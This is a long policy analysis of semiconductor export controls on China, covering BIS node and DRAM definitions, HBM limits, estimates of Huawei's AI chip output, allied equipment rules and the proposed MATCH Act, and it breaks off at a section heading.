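### How the definition of an advanced node works

BIS treats a logic chip (a chip that computes) as "advanced-node" if it is made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or smaller, or if its transistors rise above the surface of the silicon. For NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off, the threshold is 128 layers of storage cells. DRAM, a computer's working memory, has a separate test, which BIS rewrote in December 2024.

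The definition of an advanced factory decides which Chinese factories come under the end-use control, which covers even ordinary parts. BIS applies the definition building by building, so a Chinese company has a reason to put old and new production lines in adjacent buildings and order everything for the older one. In December 2024 BIS responded with a warning about physically connected factories. An exporter has to treat both buildings as advanced unless it can show that the one it supplies is not.

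Exporters often can't tell which factories are advanced, and some asked BIS to name them. The Washington think tank CSIS reported in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that SMIC, Huawei and other companies had deceived American suppliers through shell and partner companies. Many of the machines don't help exporters tell factories apart, because a factory can use the same models for 28-nanometer and 7-nanometer chips.

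### SMIC from 7 nanometers to N+3

This definition covered SMIC's 7-nanometer chips from the start, so better SMIC chips did not make it out of date. Those chips showed that SMIC still had, or could still buy, the machines needed to make them.

SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping chips made on N+1, its first 7-nanometer-class process. The evidence came from a bitcoin-mining processor that had been on sale for about a year. BIS released its first big chip rule less than three months later, on October 7, but it had been working on the rule since the spring, so the discovery cannot have prompted the drafting.

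American controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in late 2020. Huawei returned to its own phone processors with the Mate 60 Pro, which it put on sale on August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Within days, analysts found that SMIC had made the phone's Kirin 9000S processor. *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, an article on the German technology site heise online, identifies the process as N+2 and reports the view that it closely copies TSMC's N7. On September 19 Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Her statement was fair, because a teardown can show that a factory is able to make a chip but not how many it can make.

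BIS released its revised chip and equipment rules on October 17, 2023, 49 days after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. The phone may have led BIS to change some details, but BIS had spent months on the rules, so the phone could not have prompted them. The December 2024 rule, issued 461 days after the phone went on sale, is more likely to have been a response. SMIC has no access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints fine patterns in fewer steps, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints some layers in several passes, a method called multipatterning. According to CSIS, BIS stated in the December rule that it had restricted many of the newly listed machines to make multipatterning harder.

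In April 2025, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported speculation that a coming Huawei AI chip would use N+3, SMIC's next manufacturing process. On December 11, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), by the Canadian teardown company TechInsights, established that N+3 was in production. TechInsights had found it in the Kirin 9030 chip in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. It described N+3 as a further shrink of SMIC's 7-nanometer-class technology, with features still significantly larger than those of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometer processes. The public page omits the density figures, which are available only to subscribers.

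In an analysis published on June 14, 2026, Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimeter, about the same as TSMC's 5-nanometer process. N+3 is roughly 18 percent below that level. Huawei's chip is further behind in use than its density suggests. Apple's low-power core delivers 20 percent more integer performance than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of this gap comes from Huawei's designs, so it cannot be attributed to export controls alone.

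Ahmad and Wagner also reported that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group at the Chinese government's direction. BIS had restricted sales to Hua Hong by letter that spring. It is unclear whether the letters were connected to the Kirin 9030, so any estimate of how long BIS took to respond to the phone would be a guess. If SMIC's methods are spreading, BIS will have to watch more factories.

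Chipmaking machines are harder to track than chips. Kwang and Lee wrote in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, a 2026 article for the broadcaster CNA, that China is said to have begun mass production of its own immersion DUV machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to focus light more sharply. An analyst told them that the question now was whether China could make the machines reliably and get competitive yields from them. A phone teardown is unlikely to answer this, since a slice of a chip does not identify the machine that printed it. A fall in Chinese orders for equivalent Dutch machines would be better evidence that China had succeeded, but buyers also stop ordering when they have stockpiled enough.

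### Memory and the December 2024 rule

The old definition of advanced DRAM went out of date. It covered chips with a half-pitch (half the distance between neighboring lines in the memory array) of 18 nanometers or less. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that factories could pack in much more memory without shrinking the half-pitch, by using a more compact cell or by stacking layers of DRAM.

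A memory cell usually takes up about six times the square of the half-pitch. At 18 nanometers that is 6 × 0.018², or 0.0019 square micrometers. Chipmakers have long tried to shrink the cell to four times the square. A factory making such cells at 19 nanometers would need only 0.0014 square micrometers for each, about a quarter less, and would have fallen outside the old definition. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's main DRAM maker, presented a working cell of this kind at a technical conference in December 2023. The cell was built at 18 nanometers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates US export rules*.

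The old test also depended on what the manufacturer called its process. CXMT reportedly told American authorities that a process it had described as 17 nanometers was really closer to 18.5, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules* reported. That put it half a nanometer outside the control. Measuring a cell's area or a chip's capacity leaves less room for relabeling, and BIS switched to those measures. It then changed the numbers again six weeks later, as Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. A chip is now advanced if it meets any one of the tests in force:

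| Test for DRAM | Until December 2024 | From December 2, 2024 | From January 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch | 18 nm or less | Dropped | Dropped |
| Cell area (square micrometers) | None | Below 0.0019 | Below 0.0026 |
| Density (gigabits per square millimeter) | None | Above 0.288 | Above 0.20 |
| Vertical connections through each die | None | None | More than 3,000 |

The December limit on cell area matches the usual cell layout at a half-pitch of 18 nanometers, which is consistent with BIS's statement that it wanted to block future workarounds without changing what the control currently covered. CXMT's reported half-pitch of 18.5 nanometers gives a cell area of 0.00205 square micrometers, so the December limit would still not have covered its process. The January limit corresponds to a half-pitch of nearly 21 nanometers and does cover it.

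The density test gives the same result. CXMT's new DDR5 memory chip, of the type used in current computers, holds 16 gigabits on 66.99 square millimeters, or 0.239 gigabits per square millimeter, according to Electronics360's *Chinese memory vendors catching up quickly* (2025). That density falls between the December and January limits. TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025) concluded that the January rule covered all of CXMT's processes, including an older one already in mass production, and that American suppliers had begun withdrawing staff from its factories.

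BIS seems to have written its December definition to cover CXMT, missed some of the company's production, and corrected the definition in January. Forty-five days was fast for such a correction. BIS should also have read the December text more closely before release, because it set the density limit in gigabits but described an explanatory note that measures density in gigabytes, which are eight times larger.

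BIS's second change restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Without fast memory, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The October 2022 and 2023 rules had left HBM largely alone, so Chinese companies could buy it in large volumes. The new rule limits memory bandwidth density, the data a stack can move per second divided by its area. A stack that moves 460 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimeters, roughly the figures for HBM2E, has a density of about 4.2. BIS requires a license for anything above 2, which covered every HBM stack then in production. As with performance density, dividing by area keeps designers from getting around the limit with more, smaller stacks.

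High-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter qualifies for a license exception, but only if the seller has its headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries. The seller must sell directly to the company that designs the finished chip and ship straight to the site that assembles it. If the assembler sends the finished chips back to the seller, the seller must count the memory stacks in them. If more than 1 percent are missing and the seller cannot explain why, it must report this to BIS within 60 days. CSIS calculated that HBM2 can still go to China under these conditions, but HBM2E and later types cannot.

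A companion rule issued the same day added 140 organizations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries. Mondaq reported that most of the new names were Chinese, with some Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean ones. BIS said it added them for working on advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or for supporting China's partnership between the military and private firms. CXMT was not added, though Patel and colleagues reported that it had expected to be and had bought years' worth of machines during 2024.

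### How many AI chips did Huawei make in 2025?

In a rare official estimate, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House subcommittee on June 12, 2025 that Huawei's Ascend chip "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, and warned lawmakers against a false sense of security, saying China was catching up quickly.

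Less than three months later, Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, with 910Cs making up 653,000 of the 2025 total. They called Kessler's figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". In 2026, Epoch AI estimated 2025 output at 800,000. Both 2025 estimates are about four times Kessler's, but they probably rest on some of the same evidence and should not count as two separate measurements.

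Part of the gap may come from which chips Kessler was counting. Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that these were enough for 800,000 of the older 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs. If Kessler meant only chips with dies from Chinese factories, his number would be closer to the truth. But Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported it as the number of chips Huawei could make, and anyone trying to judge how much computing power China had would have understood it that way.

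Kessler's figure is low even for Chinese dies alone. To make 200,000 910Cs, Huawei needs 400,000 working dies. If three in ten dies work, each wafer yields 24, so Huawei needs about 17,000 wafers a year, or 1,400 a month. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Kessler's figure would mean that SMIC was giving Huawei's AI chips about 3 percent of its advanced capacity, or that yields were much worse than 30 percent. A small share is possible, since phone processors use smaller dies and were better business for SMIC. But SMIC could raise that share within months, so an export control could not safely rely on SMIC being unable to make more AI chips.

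SemiAnalysis sells its research and argues for tighter controls, and some of its forecasts have also been wrong. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM and, without smuggling, to make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. They thought CXMT could supply HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 of them. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. Half of these are the new Ascend 950PR. Huawei designed around the HBM shortage, as Nvidia had done with the American limits, and the 950PR probably uses a slower kind of memory common in phones, which Patel and colleagues had judged unsuitable for leading AI models.

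Counting chips also overstates the change. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of what it expects Nvidia to ship in the same year. So an official whose unit estimate was off by a factor of four could still have been right that Huawei's output was small compared with Nvidia's.

### Late discoveries and late decisions

When BIS acted late, it had sometimes learned of the problem late and sometimes known about it for a year or more. The response times below start from the first public evidence.

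| Evidence | When outsiders knew | Rule that followed | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's first 7-nanometer-class chip | Mid-2022 | October 2022 chip rule | Under 3 months, but BIS was already drafting |
| Mate 60 Pro with N+2 chip | August to September 2023 | December 2024 limits on machines for multipatterning | 461 days |
| BIS treats HBM as a sign of a restricted AI chip | October 17, 2023 | December 2024 control on HBM | 412 days |
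| CXMT's compact memory cell | December 2023 | December 2024 definition of DRAM | About a year |
| Kirin 9030 on N+3 | December 11, 2025 | None clearly tied to it | Not known |
| CXMT memory in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max | June 14, 2026 | January 2025 definition probably covers it already | None needed |
| Chinese immersion lithography machines | 2026 | None clearly tied to them | Not known |

The dies that Huawei got from TSMC through intermediaries are the clearest case of slow detection. The public learned of them only in October 2024, after a teardown of an Ascend chip. BIS changed the rules for contract chipmakers in January 2025, when Huawei already had the dies. It had found that customers could misstate a chip's performance and that a chipmaker's contract might forbid it to examine the design. But a chipmaker always knows which process it is using, so BIS told chipmakers to presume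 that a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip, unless, for example, BIS has approved its designer.

BIS was slow to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, even though it plainly knew what the memory was for. In its October 2023 rule, it told chipmakers that a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors was very likely to need a license, yet Chinese companies could still buy the memory itself until December 2024. BIS was negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments over other parts of the December 2024 package, and a shortage of technical staff may also have slowed it, but neither explains why HBM had to wait for the rest of the package.

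BIS gave companies until December 31 to comply with the HBM control it had announced on December 2. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month, after the government and the press had signaled the restriction for many months. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses about eight stacks, so this was enough for some 875,000 of them, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. BIS issues chip rules without advance comment to stop buyers from stockpiling, but here it gave them four weeks to stockpile. A grace period made sense for small makers of consumer electronics, but BIS could have limited it to them and applied the control immediately to sales for AI chips.

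Leaving CXMT off the Entity List was also a decision, since the company's progress was visible in its conference papers and in its chips on sale. Ahmad and Wagner found its memory beside the Kirin 9030 in some phones, with markings that dated the packaging to early November 2025. They judged it to be about one generation behind the Samsung memory in other phones of the series. BIS had still not added CXMT by September 2025, nine months after the big round of listings. The congressional news service Legis1 reported that at a House hearing in July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed Kessler over gaps in enforcement, and some were frustrated that the Entity List had stalled. Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT could still buy leading machines from Japanese suppliers for making the vertical connections in HBM.

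## Chipmaking equipment: American, Dutch and Japanese controls

Japanese suppliers could still sell such machines to CXMT because Japan keeps its own list of controlled equipment, which differs from the American one. Five companies make most of the world's chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML makes EUV lithography machines, and outside China only ASML and Nikon of Japan make immersion DUV machines. But for etching and deposition (removing material from a wafer and adding it), buyers can often choose between an American and a Japanese machine, so a control by one government may only shift the sale to a supplier in the other country.

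### How far American rules reached in 2022

In October 2022 BIS, acting alone, created a control list entry, 3B090, for machines it considered essential to advanced chips, most of them for deposition. The rule also restricted Americans' work for advanced Chinese factories, so within days ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The company continued to ship machines there from the Netherlands.

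BIS could not easily stop those shipments. American rules cover a foreign-made machine if enough of its value comes from controlled American parts:

American share = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the machine

For most goods going to China, American export controls cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. A €60 million machine would need more than €15 million of these parts, and ASML's DUV machines had less. The United States could also control foreign-made goods through a foreign direct product rule, but in 2022 BIS had such rules only for chips and supercomputers, not for chipmaking machines.

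The first Trump administration had met the same obstacle when a Chinese customer ordered an EUV machine. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion essay from December 2026, the machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister. The Dutch let the export license lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

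In 2022 the United States published its rule first and did most of its persuading of allies afterwards. American companies disliked this order. Lam Research told investors that the rule would reduce its 2023 revenue by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, trade lawyer Clete Willems told a House committee on February 7, 2023 that the rule had many good elements but needed better coordination. He said Dutch and Japanese companies had suggested right after the rule's release that it would help their business in China.

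### An unpublished understanding and two published lists

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington on January 27, 2023, but did not publish its terms. The first official account came on March 8, when the Dutch government told its parliament that it would control DUV lithography machines. Japan's trade minister said the next day that his government had not decided, and that it would consider measures "in light of developments in the Netherlands", according to LexBlog. Japan published a complete draft twenty-two days later, so its officials had probably been further along than he indicated.

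Japan's procedure was the most open of the three. The trade ministry published the draft on March 31 and accepted comments from anyone by website, email or post until April 29 (Baker McKenzie, *Japan to Strengthen Its Export Control Regulations*, 2023). It issued the final documents on May 23, and they took effect on July 23 (CSIS, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, 2023). The list covers 23 types of equipment and applies to every destination. Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* (2023) notes that exporters can use a simpler application for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan singled out China, without naming it, by leaving it out of this group.

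The Dutch published their regulation on June 30, and it took effect on September 1. Like the Japanese, they named no target country. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* reports that the regulation covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines and affected ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools. It also cites a Reuters report that Washington was not satisfied. ASML's slightly older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i still needed no Dutch license, although factories can use them to make 7-nanometer chips by multipatterning.

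The Dutch government told parliament that it expected to issue only 24 licenses at first and about 20 a year after that. It also confirmed that the machines had needed no license before September 1, 2023, so ASML could ship its best DUV machines to China without Dutch approval for 329 days after the American rule. From then on, ASML held licenses for deliveries until the end of the year. The government partly revoked one of them around the turn of the year, using a power in the regulation to withdraw licenses for reasons of foreign and security policy.

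| Rule | What outsiders saw first | In force | Days from final text to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2022 | The rule itself, with comments afterwards | October 7, 2022 (equipment limits) | 0 |
| Japan, 2023 | A full draft on March 31, open to comment for 30 days | July 23, 2023 | 61 |
| Netherlands, 2023 | A letter to parliament on March 8 | September 1, 2023 | 63 |
| Netherlands, 2024 | The amended text on September 6 | September 7, 2024 | 1 |
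| United States, December 2024 | Months of press reports, then the rule, with comments afterwards | December 2, 2024, with most equipment changes binding from December 31 | 0 to 29 |
| Netherlands, 2025 | The amended text on January 15 | April 1, 2025 | 76 |

Public comment accounts for little of the allies' delay. Japan took 114 days from draft to effect, of which the comment period took 30. The Dutch took 114 days from the letter to a published text and 177 from the letter to a binding rule. Both governments chose to wait two months after publishing their final rules before putting them into effect. In the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the trade minister said the wait was meant to give companies time to adapt, though it also gave their customers time to take delivery.

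### Why the allies went around the Wassenaar Arrangement

The usual place to agree on such controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral regime for arms and for civilian goods with military uses. In 1996 it replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee whose members could veto one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar's members agree on what to control, but each decides for itself whether to license a given export.

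Adding an item to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists requires the consent of all 42 members, including Russia. Western governments have been using export controls against Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so it has little reason to help them write new ones. Even an uncontroversial item can take more than a year to bind exporters, because experts review proposals during the year, members approve them at a meeting in December, and each government then has to change its own law.

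In a March 2023 letter, the Dutch government told parliament that it preferred multilateral controls because they work best, and that it would submit proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement. It still wrote a national regulation, as did Japan. Since then, governments that agree with each other have made most new chip controls by each adding a similar entry to its own law at about the same time. This doesn't require Russia's consent, as a change to the Wassenaar list would.

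The method leaves exporters with several lists that are similar but not identical. In September 2024 BIS partly addressed this with a license exception called Implemented Export Controls, which applies to the worldwide controls introduced that month on quantum computers and other emerging technologies. Exporters don't need a license to ship an item to a country that has adopted an equivalent control on it. BIS keeps the table of eligible countries and items on its website, so it doesn't have to amend the rule to reward a government that adopts a control. The exception also avoids putting American companies at a disadvantage when they sell to customers in Britain or Japan.

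The European Union has one common list of civilian goods with military uses, but its members may add national controls on security grounds, as the Dutch did. A machine could therefore need a license from the Netherlands but not from a neighboring country. The European Commission partly addressed this on September 8, 2025 by updating the common list. The update took effect on November 15, after Parliament and the member states had had the chance to object. It added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment, including items that Russia had helped keep off the Wassenaar list. On November 24, the Dutch published an order that withdrew a national supplement to the EU list and rewrote the annex to their chip equipment regulation (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). They kept the regulation itself because the common list still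 did not cover everything in it.

The EU update came more than two years after the Dutch letter, but 27 countries changed their controls together, and they had rarely done that before without consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Exemptions with a threat behind them

In its October 2023 equipment rule, BIS extended its controls to two ASML models that the Dutch had left out by removing the 25 percent threshold for American content. From November 17, 2023, these machines needed an American license if they contained any controlled American content and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The rule identified the machines by overlay, which is how exactly a machine lines up each layer with the one below. The Dutch controls covered machines accurate to 1.5 nanometers or better, and BIS extended the limit to 2.4.

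BIS did not apply the zero threshold if the country exporting the machine had put it on its own control list. The Dutch met this condition on September 6, 2024, when they extended their license requirement to the older models, effective the next day. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) gives security as the reason and stresses that officials would judge applications case by case. ASML told shareholders that licensing for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i would move from Washington to The Hague, according to the Amuse on X essay. The American restriction came 295 days before the Dutch one, and the Dutch government regained control over these licenses by adopting a similar restriction.

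In July 2024, the press reported that the Biden administration had warned allies it might use a foreign direct product rule to extend American jurisdiction to Dutch and Japanese equipment if they did not tighten their controls. By the end of the month, reporters wrote that the draft rule exempted both countries. BIS released the finished rule on December 2.

The rule covers a foreign machine if it was made with American technology or tools, or if it contains a component that was. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave integrated circuits as an example of such a component. Nearly every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, and nearly every modern machine contains chips, so a Korean-designed deposition tool can fall under American rules because of a controller chip made in Taiwan. One version of the rule applies to listed types of equipment going to China and other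 countries under a US arms embargo. The other applies to a wider set of items going to companies that BIS marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List.

BIS exempted equipment exported from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The exemption gave BIS leverage because BIS could withdraw it. Six weeks later, on January 15, 2025, the Dutch government announced further controls, requiring a license for certain measuring and inspection machines from April 1. The requirement covers machines designed to find defects of 21 nanometers or smaller, according to *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list* (van Gerven, 2025). Leading factories look for defects below 10 nanometers, so the limit covers the machines they use with some margin.

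The Dutch took 329 days to respond to American equipment rules the first time, 295 the second and 120 the third. An American threat probably sped up the third response, though it was also the smallest. The Dutch government's *Klever* (2025) calls it an expansion to "a very limited number of technologies and goods".

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan aligned their controls on selling new machines, but not on servicing machines already installed. American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Because these machines need constant maintenance and new parts, the two companies can keep machines running that they can no longer sell, and earn service revenue that their American competitors cannot.

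### What Chinese factories bought during the talks

Chinese buyers increased their purchases before the controls took full effect. Chinese customs data show that the country imported nearly $40 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2023, 14 percent more than in 2022, although its total imports fell. In December 2023, the last month of ASML's remaining licenses, China imported about $1.1 billion of lithography equipment from the Netherlands, roughly eleven times as much as a year earlier.

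ASML's accounts show the same rush by quarter. China took 8 percent of its machine sales in the first three months of 2023, while the Dutch were announcing their plans. The share was 24 percent in the second quarter and 46 percent in the third, when the regulation took effect. It reached 49 percent in early 2024. For whole years, Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) gives about 15 percent in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024. The share then fell, to 19 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. (Published shares for 2025 vary between 29 and 33 percent, probably because the higher one leaves out servicing.)

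In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that the five big toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, when the controls began. Those sales were about 39 percent of the companies' combined total. The committee attributed part of the increase to differences among the American, Japanese and Dutch rules, which let foreign companies sell to Chinese buyers that American companies had to refuse.

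There are other explanations besides stockpiling. ASML had a long backlog in 2023, and when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, it filled Chinese orders that it had accepted earlier. Chinese companies were also building many factories for older kinds of chips, which the controls were never meant to stop. The American companies did better than they had feared. In the quarter that ended in September 2023, China accounted for 48 percent of Lam's revenue. The October 2022 rule moved some sales to foreign rivals, but it also pushed Chinese buyers to order whatever was still legal from every supplier.

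The timing is still hard to explain without the controls, and the machines remain in China. The Hindustan Times article cites an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, so more than half arrived after the first Dutch regulation took effect. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have enough ASML machines in stock for three years of expansion.

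These purchases are the best argument for acting alone, because a government that needs nobody's agreement can publish a rule and enforce it the same day, before buyers can react. The United States did this in October 2022, but its rule left Dutch lithography machines untouched for almost eleven months. Only an agreement with the Dutch, or a claim of jurisdiction over foreign companies, could close that gap, and SMIC's progress at 7 nanometers depended on the kind of machines exported during those months.

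The risk of stockpiling is a weaker argument against seeking allied agreement than it looks, because buyers need both warning and time to stockpile. In September 2024 the Dutch published a rule that took effect one day later. If the Dutch and Japanese had moved that quickly in early 2023, they would have avoided most of the delay, though Japan would have had to give up its comment round or hold it afterwards, as BIS does. Hiding the talks is much harder than shortening the wait before a rule takes effect. A minister who must inform parliament cannot easily keep a plan quiet, and in 2024 reporters followed the American draft for months without any disclosure from a parliament.

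### Congress sets a deadline

BIS has made no substantial update to its equipment controls since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk. It has restricted sales to some Chinese factories by letter, and its office for work with allies has been empty. In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers of Congress to force action.

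The original House bill would have banned exports of immersion DUV machines and cryogenic etching tools to all of China. It also named the Chinese companies SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, whose factories would face a presumption of denial for equipment, parts and service. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that an amendment dropped the etching tools. In both versions, American officials would first ask allies to adopt matching controls. If the allies did not, Commerce would have to apply American controls to their companies.

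Most press coverage gives the allies 150 days. That is the Senate's figure, and the House committee approved a longer one:

| | House committee text, April 2026 | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Longest wait | 300 days | 240 days |
| What triggers American controls | Officials cannot certify that all allied supplier countries have matched | Officials find that diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially harm security |

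The Senate's trigger leaves the administration a good deal of judgment, while the House's leaves almost none. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), one country's failure is enough to prevent certification, although the controls that follow apply to exports from the countries that fell short. American jurisdiction would extend to a foreign machine with any controlled American content, or with a chip presumably made using American technology. BIS would send "is informed" letters to the heads of foreign toolmakers, describing their new obligations and the penalties. ECRA section 1762's exemption from public comment and ordinary court review would apply, though the public could submit information confidentially.

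The House text is less permanent than ChinaTalk suggested when it wrote that the bill would make controls almost immutable. The bill expires five years after enactment, and officials may lift the American controls on a country whose own rules catch up. If that country later weakens its rules, officials must reimpose the controls within 60 days. The clause on reimposing controls mistakenly refers to the subsection on certification instead of the one that imposes them.

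A long deadline announced in advance also encourages the stockpiling that the bill's sponsors complain about. China accounted for 29.1 percent of ASML's sales in 2025 (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML's revenue was €32.7 billion, so its sales to China averaged about €26 million a day, or more than €6 billion over 240 days. The bill would not cover all of these sales, but buyers who knew the date would try to buy earlier. The House bill sets a condition on stockpiling for extensions of the deadline but not for the first 240 days. To extend it, Commerce would have to certify that an extension served national security despite the risk of stockpiling, and report what it had done to prevent stockpiling.

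That makes servicing the more powerful part of the bill, because it would affect machines that China already has. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields in Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months, and ChinaTalk cites experts who expect the machines to stop working within a year. But ChinaTalk adds that ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers in China, who could keep repairing the machines for another employer. Spare parts would be the harder problem. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, and the current suppliers are ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might replace them, but nobody has tested how well it would do so.

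A full ban on servicing would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen. He also argues that tighter restrictions would speed up Chinese competitors. There is some support for this in an estimate by the broker Bernstein, cited in the Hindustan Times article, that Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Controls tightened in those years, but Chinese subsidies were also heavy, and ASML has an obvious interest in the argument. According to the same article, China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

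The Dutch government objects partly to the content of the MATCH Act, but mostly to Washington deciding for the Netherlands. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the bill went "too far" because it covers technology that cannot make AI chips, according to *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The Dutch did not object to cooperation itself. In June, Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, the same week he was lobbying against the bill, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. In December, the lower house of the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS om ASML te ontzien bij exportbeperkin*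 (2026).

The sponsors argue from fairness as well as security. American toolmakers have given up business in China since 2022 expecting the allies to follow, and the allies have not done so on servicing. The threat of American jurisdiction has also influenced the Dutch before. But in 2023 and 2024 BIS could decide when to make that threat and what to accept in return, and it accepted Dutch rules that were similar to the American ones but not identical. Under the House text, allied controls would need to have the same practical effect as American ones by a fixed date. A Dutch minister who has told parliament that the country will not be dictated to would find that harder to accept than the quiet exchange of September 2024.

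In early December, the last congressional leader whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators changed little, except that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines, which the bill had previously banned outright. How much this concession helps toolmakers depends on how BIS would judge the applications. The April House text already required a license, but it also told agencies to certify that they reviewed servicing requests by the same standard as sales, which is a presumption of denial.

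Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. Sjoerdsma has said that if Congress passes it anyway, the Netherlands will try to keep it from taking effect.

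## Controls by private letter: Nvidia's H20 and the 2026 rule on H200 sales

BIS can impose a license requirement without warning by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which binds the company on receipt. The Dutch government, by contrast, has had months to lobby against the MATCH Act because Congress writes its bills in public.

BIS also sends letters that create no license requirement, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) explains how they differ. In a "supplier list" letter, BIS names a foreign company that has dealt with buyers or countries of concern. In a "red flag" letter, it warns an exporter that a customer may have illegally passed on the kind of goods it bought from that exporter. In a Project Guardian request, it asks a company to watch for a certain buyer or for inquiries about a certain product. A company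 that ignores these warnings risks harsher treatment if BIS later takes action against it, but only an "is informed" letter changes what a company needs a license for.

### What BIS needs before it can send a letter

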